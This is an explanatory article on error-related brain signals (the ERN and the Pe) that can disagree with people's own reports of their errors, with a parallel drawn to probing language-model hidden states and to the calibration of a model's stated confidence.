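# Brain and bodily error signals that disagree with self-report, and the parallel with language model confidence

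## Error signals, reports of errors, and how the two are compared

People sometimes don't report an error they made in a simple task when asked, even though their brain activity, eye movements or heart rate differ from those after a correct action. Psychologists have compared these signals with self-reports since about 2000. Similarly, a language model may express high confidence in a wrong answer while a simple classifier, trained on the numbers inside the model, classifies the answer as probably wrong.

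Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, gave students the antisaccade task (a saccade is a quick jump of the eyes). Each student looked at a dot in the middle of a screen with four squares around it. The dot disappeared, a white circle flashed in one of the squares, and the student had to look at the opposite square as fast as possible, despite the reflex to look at the flash. One second after the flash, a cross appeared in the correct square, and the student was then supposed to press the space bar if they had looked towards the circle. In a typical unreported error, the student's eyes set off towards the circle about 200 milliseconds after it appeared and swung back to the correct square about 200 milliseconds later, but the student did not press the space bar.

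The fast correction shows that the student had understood the instruction and that information about the right target had reached the system that moves the eyes. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, call such errors slips and distinguish them from mistakes, in which the person lacks the information needed for the right response, perhaps because they blinked when the stimulus came on. Someone who makes a mistake also lacks the information needed to detect it, so Shalgi and Deouell look for unnoticed error detection only among slips. People can also correct a slip without reporting it, or report it without immediately correcting it. In another antisaccade experiment, Harsay, Spaan and colleagues (2012), in *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, found that people immediately corrected 93.1% of the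 errors they did not report and only 63.5% of those they did.

### The ERN and the Pe

Scalp electrodes record the summed activity of many neurons, and the signal from a single error is small compared with the fluctuations around it. Researchers therefore take a segment of the recording around each of the participant's responses, align the segments to the start of the response, and average them. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the response tends to cancel out. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of trials, so averaging 100 errors reduces it tenfold.

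After errors, the averaged EEG shows a sharp negative voltage over the front and centre of the scalp, called the error-related negativity (ERN), which peaks within about 100 milliseconds. Falkenstein and colleagues described it in 1991 as the error negativity (Ne), and Gehring and colleagues gave it its more common name in 1993. A slower positive voltage, the error positivity (Pe), usually follows over the centre and back of the scalp, about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error. Correct responses produce a smaller early negative voltage, the correct-related negativity (CRN). The ERN can begin as early as the first muscle activity of the wrong response, before the brain could have received sensory feedback from the movement. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues took this to mean that the ERN depends on signals inside the brain, while the Pe comes late enough to also draw on sensation from the eyes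 or limbs. Researchers still disagree about exactly what computation the ERN reflects.

In the antisaccade task, the eyes left the centre after about 200 milliseconds on errors and 323 milliseconds on correct trials, so the brain's response to the flash overlapped with its response to the movement by different amounts. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues therefore compared errors only with the fastest correct trials, which averaged 214 milliseconds. They also averaged leftward and rightward movements together, because each eye carries an electrical charge and a sideways movement produces a voltage that would otherwise obscure the brain's. They measured the ERN from peak to peak and the Pe as the mean voltage between 200 and 400 milliseconds. Other laboratories use somewhat different windows, so amplitudes from different papers are not exactly comparable.

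Averaging also hides differences between individual errors. If half of a person's unreported errors produce an ERN of 10 microvolts and the other half produce none, the average is 5 microvolts. The average would be the same if every unreported error produced an ERN of 5 microvolts. Much of the disagreement over unreported errors is about which of these situations an average reflects.

### Where the signals arise

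A voltage pattern on the scalp does not reveal its source, because many arrangements of activity inside the head could produce it. In 1994 researchers showed that a single source in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, could account for the ERN. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, put little trust in that result because of this ambiguity, because the head models of the time were crude, and because people's brains fold differently. About 70% of people have an extra groove above the cingulate one, and a change in folding changes the direction the source faces, which alters the voltage at the scalp.

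Better evidence comes from electrodes inside the brain. Surgeons sometimes place them in the medial frontal cortex of patients with epilepsy to find where seizures start, and some patients agree to do simple tasks while the electrodes are in place. Fu and colleagues review such recordings together with similar ones from macaques. In both species, some neurons change their firing most strongly about 100 milliseconds after a wrong action, before any outside feedback arrives. Some of these error neurons fire more after errors than after correct responses, and others fire less. In humans, those that fire less make up 40% of error neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies in front of the areas that control movement, and 26% in the middle part of the cingulate cortex. The local electrical response to an error peaks at about 100 milliseconds in the pre-supplementary motor area and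 about 130 milliseconds in the mid-cingulate cortex, and its size on a given trial predicts how strongly the error neurons there fire.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the two regions generate the ERN jointly. The review *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* reports the same order in humans, with error signals appearing in the supplementary motor areas before the cingulate cortex. It adds that part of the supplementary motor area also responds after correct actions, which suggests one possible origin for the CRN.

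The source of the Pe is less clear. Dali, Brosnan and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, list earlier work that traced it to the front of the cingulate cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex. Its link with reports is firmer. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) note in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that experiments frequently find a larger Pe on errors that people signal than on errors they do not.

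Errors also affect the rest of the body. The heart slows briefly, the pupils widen, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. In *Error Awareness Revisited*, Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2011) tracked heart rate and pupil size for more than five seconds after each eye movement, but asked for the person's report within the first two seconds. Changes this slow could result from noticing an error as easily as they could help cause it, and Klein, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2013) wrote in *Editorial for E-Book* that it was still debated which comes first.

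### Asking people about their errors

Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, point out that every experiment on error awareness, meaning the noticing of one's own error, sorts errors by what the person reports. Whether the person noticed an unreported error must therefore be inferred. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out that someone had been briefly aware of an error and lost that awareness before the cross appeared. They also thought a yes-or-no classification was too crude to capture partial awareness.

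Experimenters collect reports in two main ways. One is a button that people press only when they notice an error, like the space bar in the antisaccade trial. Someone who doesn't press it may have noticed nothing, had a doubt too weak to act on, or been too slow. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, warn that an error button may bias people towards not signalling, especially when the next trial follows quickly, so that partly noticed errors end up among the unreported ones. *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage*, a study of patients with brain injury that used such a button, acknowledges that the method depends heavily on how ready each person is to act on a feeling of having erred.

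In the brain-imaging experiment by Dali and colleagues, people varied widely in how many of their errors they reported. Participants pressed a button for most coloured words and held back for some. After a wrong press, they were to signal the error by pressing a different button on the next word, which came 1.5 seconds after the last. Of 473 participants, 37 never signalled an error, and the researchers excluded them. Among the 402 people in the final sample, the share of errors reported ranged from 22% to 99%. Some of that spread must come from differences in what people noticed, and some probably comes from differences in how they used the button, but the data cannot separate the two.

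The other method is to ask after every trial. Kirschner and colleagues had people judge whether numbers were above or below 55, with special rules for a few of them. After each response a question mark appeared, and the person had 1.2 seconds to press one button for "correct" or another for "error". Wessel and colleagues asked a similar question after each eye movement and discarded trials without an answer, so a missing answer was not counted as a denial. Asking every time also avoids a problem with the error button, which requires an extra movement only for reported errors. Preparing that movement may itself alter the brain recording or the speed of the next response. The effect on speed matters for studies of post-error slowing, the tendency to respond more slowly after an error, which Rabbitt first described in the 1960s.

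The choice of method is a less certain explanation for why experiments disagree about the ERN. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the error button is one reason a family of complex button-pressing tasks has mostly shown no link between the ERN and reports. But Shalgi and Deouell compared the studies that found a link with those that did not, and saw no systematic difference in design that would have biased people against reporting.

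Asking after every trial still leaves each person to decide how sure is sure enough. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, splits a set of reports into two parts. It assumes that each response leaves the person with some amount of evidence that they erred, usually more after errors than after correct responses but with overlap between the two. The reporting threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before saying "error". Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two distributions of evidence, and it does not depend on where the threshold lies. In the simplest version of the theory,

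d' = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of errors the person reports, F is the share of correct responses they wrongly report as errors, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

In the group averages from Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, students correctly reported errors on 7.4% of trials and left errors unreported on 11.2%, so H is about 40%. They falsely reported errors on 1.5% of trials and gave correct, unflagged responses on 79.9%, so F is about 1.8%. These rates give a d' of roughly 1.8. The students missed most of their errors, but their reports were still quite informative because they almost never reported an error that had not happened. A high reporting threshold would produce this pattern.

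### The corresponding measurements in a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, every layer of the model turns the numbers it receives into a new list, often thousands of numbers long, called the hidden state for that layer and position. The hidden state is the closest thing in a model to a brain recording, but researchers can read all of it exactly, without averaging.

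Researchers train a linear probe to find out whether a model's hidden states contain information about errors. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust the weights using many answers they have already marked as right or wrong. If the probe then scores new wrong answers higher than new right ones, the hidden states contain information that separates them. This doesn't show that the model itself uses that information, since the probe learned to separate the answers from the researchers' marking.

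Two other quantities come from the model's output. The token probability is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text as it generates it. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. This figure reflects wording as well as content, because a model that could phrase the same fact in five ways spreads its probability over all five. Stated confidence, the counterpart of a person's report, is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%".

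Researchers commonly compare such signals by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives five answers, three of them wrong, and a probe for wrongness scores the wrong answers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and the right ones 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but one (0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

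Now suppose the model states 95% confidence in all five answers. Every pair is a tie, so its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 as a signal of error. The model is also poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right, and only 40% of these answers are right. If the model had stated 40% every time, its calibration over the five answers would have been perfect, but its AUROC would still have been 0.5. Retraining a model to state lower numbers can therefore fix its calibration without making its confidence any better at picking out the wrong answers.

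### Present, equally large, or a better predictor

Papers on both people and language models report that an internal signal "detects" errors that go unreported. This can mean three different things, and each needs a separate comparison.

Researchers have to compare unreported errors with correct responses to show that a signal is present on those errors. For the ERN, this means finding a response larger than the CRN. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found a clear ERN on unreported errors, but they averaged across those errors, so it could have come from only some of them. Shalgi and Deouell had people judge each response as right or wrong and then bet money on the judgement. When people made an error and bet heavily that they had been correct, the early negative voltage was about as large as the CRN. The ERN on "unreported" errors may therefore come largely from errors that people half noticed.

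The betting result calls for caution for two reasons. First, it rests on failing to find a difference, which is weak evidence unless there are many errors that people confidently missed. Second, a person may be confident in a wrong response because they misread the stimulus, in which case the brain had nothing to detect. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had already raised the second point about an earlier experiment with faint letters, where wrong responses that people felt sure were correct produced only a small ERN.

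The claim that a signal is equally large on reported and unreported errors is stronger and requires comparing the two directly. Shalgi and Deouell counted eleven studies that replicated the finding of similar ERNs and six that found a larger ERN on reported errors. But finding no significant difference in a small sample is poor evidence of equality. The group behind the imaging study by Dali and colleagues had earlier found no difference in cingulate activity between reported and unreported errors with 13 participants, and again with 16. They found more activity on reported errors with 27 participants, and again with 402. These studies measured blood flow, which cannot isolate the ERN, but the same concern about sample size applies to ERN studies. Shalgi and Deouell point out that small samples do not explain everything, because most of the studies that found similar ERNs also detected a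 difference between unreported errors and correct responses. However, a signal can easily be present on unreported errors and still be smaller than on reported ones.

Neither finding shows that the signal predicts errors better than the report does. To test that, researchers need to score both on the same individual trials with the same measure. The students' yes-or-no reports in the antisaccade experiment have an AUROC of about 0.69, so a hypothetical brain signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would beat them. But a yes-or-no report leaves out most of the evidence behind it. If the simplest version of signal detection theory holds, a d' of 1.8 means that the students' own evidence, reported on a fine scale, would have reached an AUROC of about 0.90, well above the brain signal's. A fair comparison therefore uses graded confidence, such as the size of a bet. Language models can give a percentage,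 but a model that answers "95%" to nearly everything is in effect giving a yes-or-no report with a threshold that puts nearly every answer on the same side.

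## Eye-movement errors that people do not report

People usually notice when they press a wrong button, so the first ERN experiments had few unreported errors to study. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues turned to eye movements because people often miss their own errors in the antisaccade task. Mokler and Fischer had found in 1999 that people looked the wrong way on 19% of trials and noticed only half of those errors. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues expected the Pe, but not the ERN, to vary with whether people noticed an error, and two earlier findings supported this. When the muscles of the wrong hand tensed too weakly to press a button and the correct hand then responded, the EEG showed a clear ERN but no Pe. In another experiment, hypnosis nearly abolished the Pe in highly susceptible people but left their ERN unchanged.

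### The 2001 experiment

Fifteen students each did 800 trials. To make the task hard, the researchers let the flash appear in any of four squares, removed the central dot 200 milliseconds before the flash, and, on half of the trials, briefly thickened the outline of the correct square just before the flash. About four in five errors came on trials with this last cue, even though it marked the correct square. One proposed explanation is that people who have practised looking away from sudden changes also look away from the cue, and so look to the wrong side.

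The researchers excluded the trials in which the flash appeared above or below the centre, a fifth of the total, because vertical eye movements disturb the EEG too much. They also excluded roughly a tenth of the remaining trials. That left about 576 trials per student, including about 43 reported and 65 unreported errors.

Students' eyes started moving at about the same time on reported and unreported errors. But students started correcting unreported errors sooner, after 200 milliseconds on average compared with 314 for reported errors. Unreported movements were also a little smaller, at 7.8 degrees of visual angle compared with 8.7. Neither difference fully explains why students noticed some errors and missed others, because many reported and unreported errors had the same size and correction time.

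Mokler, Fischer and others had suggested that people notice the error when their attention follows their eyes to the flash. If attention instead moves straight to the correct square while the eyes go to the flash, the person experiences a correct movement. This would also explain why unreported errors were corrected faster, since only the eyes would have to change course. It does not explain why the unreported movements were smaller.

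On both reported and unreported errors, a negative voltage began at about the start of the eye movement and peaked about 80 milliseconds later. Its size did not differ significantly between the two (F = 1.3, p = .28). The Pe was much larger on reported errors (F = 14.7, p < .003), although a small Pe remained on unreported ones. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggested that this small Pe came from errors that students had partly noticed but decided not to report. Students slowed down only after reported errors. Their next correct movement took 349 milliseconds to start after a reported error, compared with 321 after an unreported one and 323 for correct movements overall.

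Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that the brain monitors its actions through two processes. In their account, the early one produces the ERN and detects a wrong command whether or not the person notices the error. The later one produces the Pe, is associated with noticing the error, and may also help the person adjust afterwards. They added that their experiment may have underestimated the ERN on unreported errors, because those errors were smaller and smaller errors tend to produce smaller ERNs.

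### Why faint letters could not settle the question

Scheffers and Coles had found a different result in an experiment published in 2000. They briefly showed people a row of five letters and asked them to press one button if the middle letter was an H and another if it was an S. The other four letters could match the middle one or conflict with it. They made the letters faint so that people would often be unsure what they had seen. After each trial, people rated their response on a five-point scale from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct".

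The ERN followed these ratings whether or not the response was right. It was large after correct responses that people felt sure were wrong and small after wrong responses that they felt sure were right.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues did not dispute the result, but they thought it showed little about unnoticed slips. They favoured the theory that the ERN reflects a mismatch between the response the brain commanded and the response it takes to be required. If a person misreads a faint H as an S and presses the button for S, the command matches the letter they think they saw, so there is no mismatch to produce an ERN. The person also rates the response "sure correct", because the rating depends on the same misread letter. The ERN and the rating would therefore agree even if the ERN had nothing to do with awareness.

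To separate the two, an experiment needs slips that people do not report, and the antisaccade task provides them.

### The same task with a different result

Wessel and colleagues used the antisaccade task again in 2011, mainly to measure heart rate and pupil size, and did not expect the ERN to depend on whether people reported their errors. In their first experiment, 17 people did 424 trials each, with two squares and a slower pace than in 2001. Participants reported errors on 14% of trials and made unreported errors on 8.5%. The ERN was larger on reported errors than on unreported ones (t = 2.2, p < .05). On unreported errors, it did not differ significantly from the CRN.

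Because this result was surprising, they ran a second experiment in which 17 people each completed 800 trials with the same timing and screen layout as the 2001 study. The ERN was again larger on reported errors (−1.2 microvolts) than on unreported ones (−0.5 microvolts; t = 2.2, p < .05).

In the second experiment, correct responses produced an early voltage of −1.25 microvolts, slightly larger than that of reported errors. The early voltage therefore did not separate errors from correct responses, and unreported errors differed only because they produced less of it. When Wessel and colleagues compared equal numbers of trials with the same cues, reported errors produced a slightly larger voltage than correct responses, but the trials were not matched for speed. Correct movements started after about 254 milliseconds and errors after about 150 to 165, so the brain's response to the flash could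 still have distorted the comparison. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had used only their fastest correct trials to avoid this problem. The comparison between reported and unreported errors is safer because those movements started at similar times.

Wessel and colleagues also measured how quickly people judged their own accuracy, treating speed as a sign of certainty. In the second experiment, the ERN was larger on reported errors that people judged quickly than on those they judged slowly (t = 2.65, p < .01). Among slow judgements, reported and unreported errors had similar ERNs. The overall difference between reported and unreported errors therefore came mostly from errors that people reported quickly. The first experiment showed no link between the ERN and the speed of the judgement. Wessel and colleagues suggest that its longer wait before the question gave people time to decide before it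 appeared.

### What a non-significant difference leaves open

The 2001 result is often cited as evidence that the ERN is equally large on reported and unreported errors. An F of 1.3 does not show that. When each person contributes one difference between two conditions, F is the square of t, and t is the average difference divided by its standard error. Dividing t by the square root of the number of people gives the average difference in units of how much that difference varies from person to person:

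t = √1.3 ≈ 1.14

d = 1.14 / √15 ≈ 0.29

With 15 people, the 95% interval around this figure extends about 0.5 in each direction, from roughly −0.2 to 0.8. It includes zero, so the result was not significant, but it also includes differences that most psychologists would call large. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, an experiment with 15 people would fail to detect it more than half of the time. A result near zero could support a claim that the two ERNs are nearly equal only if the interval were narrowed to 0.2 on either side, which would take about 100 people.

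The F statistic does not show which ERN was larger, but according to Wessel and colleagues, the 2001 ERN was numerically larger on *unreported* errors. If a larger ERN on reported errors counts as positive, the 2001 difference is about −0.29 (interval −0.8 to 0.2). The same calculation gives about 0.53 for each of the 2011 experiments (interval about 0 to 1).

This makes small samples a less satisfying explanation for the disagreement. If both experiments had measured the same true difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 0.8 between them only about 3% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because these two contrasting results were picked from a larger literature. Still, the experiments may have measured different things.

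### How the two experiments differed

Wessel and colleagues point to a difference in how people reported their errors. In 2001, students who were unsure could choose not to press the space bar, while the participants in 2011 had to choose between "correct" and "wrong" after every movement.

The reporting rates fit this explanation. Students in 2001 left 60% of their errors unreported, and participants in the second 2011 experiment left 32%. If the students would also have denied only 32% when asked each time, then they would have admitted nearly half of their unreported errors (28 out of every 60). If those errors produced a full ERN and the others produced none, the average ERN on unreported errors would be a little under half as large as on reported ones. The students' hesitation could therefore have hidden about half of a real difference. It could not have made the ERN larger on unreported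 errors than on reported ones, so some of the gap must come from chance or something else.

Other experiments give the explanation mixed support. Two antisaccade experiments from 2007, one by Endrass, Reuter and Kathmann and a brain-imaging version by Klein and colleagues, had people answer after every trial. Neither found a significant difference between reported and unreported errors, but in both the signal was numerically larger on reported errors, as in 2011. Outside the antisaccade task, two groups used an error button in tasks where people had to hold back some responses. O'Connell and colleagues (2007) found a numerically larger ERN on unreported errors, and Shalgi, Barkan and Deouell (2009) found the opposite.

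The cues also differed, although Wessel and colleagues do not list this among the remaining differences. The cue always marked the correct square in the 2001 experiment, but half of the cues in the 2011 experiment marked the square where the flash was about to appear. Those trials produced the most errors, especially reported ones, while errors were less frequent with a cue on the correct square than with no cue. The errors in the two experiments therefore probably arose in somewhat different ways.

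Reported and unreported errors may have different causes, even within one experiment. In *Error awareness and antisaccade performance*, Taylor and Hutton (2011) told some people to wait before moving their eyes. This reduced the number of errors that people noticed and left the number of unnoticed errors unchanged. Giving people a second task at the same time, such as tapping a pattern or calling out random numbers, increased the number of noticed errors and again left unnoticed ones unchanged. If all the errors had the same causes and people noticed only some of them, both numbers should have risen or fallen together.

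A difference in the ERN could then reflect the kind of error rather than whether the person noticed it. In both 2011 experiments, the eyes moved further on reported errors than on unreported ones. Wessel and colleagues note that leading theories predict a larger ERN after a larger wrong movement. Larger movements may also be easier to notice, so the ERN could be larger on reported errors without helping people notice them.

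### Confidence and the mixture of errors

According to the review *Error awareness and the insula*, researchers had long assumed that every error produced an ERN and that awareness did not affect it. That view had started to change by the early 2010s, after the experiment by Wessel and colleagues and others with faint or masked images showed that the ERN could vary with awareness too. Wessel reviewed thirteen studies in 2012 and concluded that neither the use of hard-to-see images nor whether people corrected their errors explained why only some of the studies found that the ERN varied with awareness. Wessel thought that many of the studies that found no such effect had too few participants.

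Shalgi and Deouell proposed instead that studies differ in how many half-noticed errors they count as unreported. Their betting experiment gave some direct support for this. The ERN was largest when people confidently admitted an error, and about the size of the CRN when they confidently denied one. When people bet little, the voltage was between these two levels, whether the response was correct, a reported error or an unreported error.

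Under this account, two groups of people with identical brain responses could give opposite results. Suppose one group reports an error at the first doubt, while the other reports only errors it is sure of. The first group's unreported errors would be mostly unnoticed, so the average ERN for those errors would be small. The second group's unreported errors would include many doubtful ones, which would make the average larger.

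Shalgi and Deouell mention one result that does not fit their account neatly. Steinhauser and Yeung used rewards to make people more or less willing to report errors in a brightness task. The account predicts that reported errors should have a smaller average ERN when people also report doubtful ones, but Steinhauser and Yeung found no such change. The errors in that task came from hard-to-judge images, so the result may not apply to slips in an easy task.

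### Larger samples and other tasks

Kirschner and colleagues analysed each error separately instead of averaging. They recorded EEG from 32 of the people who did their number task, in which a typical participant made about 116 errors in 1,000 trials and reported 58% of those errors. For each person, they fitted a regression that predicted the voltage after each error from whether the person reported it and how quickly they made that judgement. The regression also accounted for reaction time and features of the number on the screen.

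The voltage 60 milliseconds after the response was about 2 microvolts more negative on reported errors than on unreported ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference just missed significance (p = .057), but it became significant when the researchers also controlled for the variable delay before each number (p = .036). The result is fragile because it depends on that one added control. More convincingly, the difference varied with the speed of the judgement (p < .001), and the ERN was largest on errors that people quickly admitted. Wessel and colleagues had found this pattern in eye movements, so it now appears in two quite different tasks.

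The researchers also trained a classifier on the voltages across the whole scalp to predict which errors a person would report. It is similar to a linear probe on a language model, except that it learned to predict reports of errors rather than the errors themselves. It was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did best 258 milliseconds after the response, when the Pe occurs.

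Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, found almost no difference in the ordinary ERN between errors people reported and errors they did not. They showed 31 people a series of colour words. Participants had to press a button for most words but hold back if a word was repeated or if its ink colour did not match its meaning. After each press, participants said whether it had been right, and they reported 81% of their errors. The ERN was −1.32 microvolts on reported errors and −1.09 on unreported ones, a standardised difference of 0.09.

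The researchers then filtered the EEG to keep only the theta band, activity that rises and falls four to eight times a second, which earlier work had linked to the ERN. In this band, the voltage was more negative on reported errors than on unreported ones (−1.18 versus −0.70 microvolts, p = .032). They suggest that faster brain activity had hidden the difference. But they also tested two faster bands and found no significant difference in either. The theta result would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests.

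Wang and colleagues offer a reason why noticed errors might produce a larger ERN than unnoticed ones in some tasks but not in others. When someone presses the wrong one of two buttons, the brain may go on preparing the correct press, and the conflict between the two presses could enlarge the ERN on errors the person notices. When the correct response was not to press at all, there is no second press to prepare, so the effect should be weaker. This could explain why tasks that require holding back a response often show no difference, but it cannot explain why antisaccade experiments disagree with one another.

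Five of these experiments provide enough information for a rough comparison. Positive numbers mean a larger ERN on reported errors.

| Experiment | People | How people reported errors | Standardised difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, eye movements | 15 | Button for errors only | −0.29 | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| Wessel and colleagues, first experiment | 17 | Question after every trial | 0.53 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
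| Wessel and colleagues, second experiment | 17 | Question after every trial | 0.53 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, unfiltered ERN | 31 | Question after every press | 0.09 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| Kirschner and colleagues, number task | 32 | Question after every trial | 0.44 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

The average difference, weighted by the number of people, is about 0.27. Allowing the true difference to vary between experiments gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.55. The figure for the number task is probably too high, because it comes from the moment when the effect was strongest. The comparison also leaves out most of the literature, so it can't replace a meta-analysis. Still, it suggests that the ERN is on average somewhat larger on reported errors, and that the difference is small enough that experiments with 15 or 20 people will often miss it.

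The brain-imaging study of 402 people by Dali and colleagues has far more statistical power, but its evidence about the ERN is indirect. The cingulate area that was more active on reported errors was centred towards the front, which some researchers consider a source of the Pe. Recordings from inside the brain have found error signals at the time of the ERN in the middle part of the cingulate.

Some of the activity also probably came from making the report. Participants signalled an error on the next word, and blood flow changes too slowly to separate two events so close together. The largest area that was more active on reported errors was in the left postcentral gyrus, which receives sensation from the right side of the body, and participants pressed all the buttons with their right hand. Dali and colleagues also found no significant link between a person's cingulate activity on reported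 errors and the share of errors they reported.

### The Pe and slowing after errors

The difference in the Pe has replicated much more consistently than the difference in the ERN. Both experiments by Wessel and colleagues found a larger Pe on reported errors, as did Kirschner and colleagues. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the standardised difference in the Pe was 1.40, about fifteen times the difference in the ERN from the same people. Eye-movement experiments have a weakness here, because people correct unreported errors sooner, so the corrections for reported and unreported errors come at different points while researchers are measuring the Pe. The two button-pressing experiments do not have this problem, and they also found a larger Pe on reported errors.

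Findings on slowing after errors are less consistent. In the second experiment by Wessel and colleagues, people took 258 milliseconds to start a movement after a reported error, 238 after an unreported error and 241 after a correct response, much as in 2001. Their slower first experiment showed no significant slowing overall. Kirschner and colleagues found that people slowed by about 11.5 milliseconds after reported errors and not significantly after unreported ones. But a direct comparison found no difference between the two kinds of error, so these results do not show that people slow more after errors they report.

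Dali and colleagues found the reverse. People slowed by 19 milliseconds after unreported errors but by only 6 milliseconds after reported ones. The researchers had to measure this three words after the error because people used the next word to report it. They think the result is specific to the task. Someone who has not noticed the error may still be expecting a word that requires them to hold back a response, and may respond cautiously until it comes.

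*Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* (2026) says that people can adjust their behaviour after an error without being aware of it, but that these adjustments seem more effective with awareness. It also notes that researchers still disagree about why people slow down after errors. They may do so to be more careful, or because dealing with a rare event takes time. If someone doesn't slow down after an unreported error, that is therefore weak evidence that their brain failed to register it.

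### Whether unreported errors produce an ERN at all

The 2001 evidence that unreported errors produce an ERN is weaker than it looks. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues subtracted the voltage on correct trials from the voltage on errors, then measured the drop from the highest point before the eye movement to the lowest point after it. Random noise also has high and low points, so this method tends to give a drop even when there is no ERN. This partly explains why their test for an ERN was so significant (F = 72.6). The averaged recording, which shows a clear negative peak at the expected time, is better evidence.

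In an independent test by Wang and colleagues, unreported errors produced −1.09 microvolts and correct presses +0.24 (p = .024). The difference also appeared in the filtered signal (p = .01). In the first experiment by Wessel and colleagues, unreported errors did not differ significantly from correct responses, but with 17 people it could easily have missed a small ERN.

The strongest evidence against an ERN on truly unnoticed errors is still the betting experiment by Shalgi and Deouell. Misreading is a less likely explanation there than with the faint letters, because the objects were easy to see. Neither Nieuwenhuis and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues asked people how confident they were, so their unreported errors could include many that people had half noticed.

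These results are compatible. People often deny an error that their brain responded to within a tenth of a second, but the response seems to be weaker the more confident they are in the denial. The ERN is therefore good evidence that a yes-or-no report leaves out some of what the brain has registered, but not that the brain detects errors the person is entirely unaware of. Showing that would require an experiment in which people clearly saw what they were responding to, confidently denied many of their errors, and had a larger early voltage on those errors than on equally fast correct responses.

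## The later brain signal and the threshold for reporting an error

The Pe may be larger on reported errors because it results from noticing an error, or because it is part of how people come to notice one. Since 2010, many researchers have favoured the second view. They think the brain keeps processing the stimulus and the movement after a response, evidence of an error builds up, and the person reports the error if this evidence passes a threshold. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, review the work behind this account and argue that the Pe reflects the build-up of evidence. In their version, one threshold is enough for yes-or-no reports, and several thresholds produce graded confidence.

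### One signal with a high or low threshold

Suppose a person's evidence of an error averages 1.5 after errors and 0 after correct responses, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The person reports an error only when the evidence is above 2. The average evidence after an error is half a standard deviation below that threshold, so the person reports only about 31% of their errors. They also wrongly report about 2% of their correct responses as errors.

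The unreported errors are the ones with evidence below 2. Their average is

1.5 − φ(0.5) / Φ(0.5) = 1.5 − 0.352 / 0.691 ≈ 1.0,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. An experimenter who could record this evidence would therefore find a clear error signal on unreported errors, even though there is only one signal and the person's reports depend entirely on it.

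The recorded signal would also predict errors better than the reports (AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.64) only because a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of the evidence.

If the person becomes more willing to report errors and lowers the threshold to 0.5, the evidence stays the same but the averages change:

| | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 31% | 84% |
| Correct responses reported as errors | 2% | 31% |
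| Average evidence on all errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average evidence on reported errors | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Average evidence on unreported errors | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With the lower threshold, unreported errors have no more evidence of an error, on average, than correct responses do. The "error signal on unreported errors" disappears even though the person's ability to detect errors is unchanged.

If a single signal drives error reports, it has to be larger on reported errors than on unreported ones. A high reporting threshold could therefore explain the small Pe on unreported errors in the 2001 antisaccade experiment, but not a signal that is equally large on both kinds of error.

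### Changing the threshold with money

In *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring* (2010), Steinhauser and Yeung tested this account by changing people's threshold while keeping the task the same. Sixteen people saw two boxes of random black and white pixels for 160 milliseconds and pressed a key to show which box was brighter. Half a second after the response, the word "error?" appeared, and they had one second to press the space bar if they thought they had been wrong. The researchers set the difficulty separately for each person so that everyone would make plenty of errors and miss some of them.

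People earned 2 pence whenever they judged their own response correctly. In one condition, they lost 10 pence for reporting an error they had not made and 2 pence for missing a real one. The other condition reversed these penalties. Each person did 240 trials per condition.

The incentives changed how often people reported errors. People reported 43.3% of their errors when false reports were heavily penalized and 82.1% when missed errors were. They also reported errors on more of their correct responses, 21.0% compared with 4.6%. Their sensitivity (d') changed little, from 1.66 to 1.82.

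If the Pe reflected the decision that an error had occurred, its average over all errors should have been larger with the low threshold, because people then reported almost twice as many errors. If the Pe reflected the evidence behind the decision, the average over all errors should have stayed the same, and the average over reported errors should have been larger with the high threshold, as in the table above.

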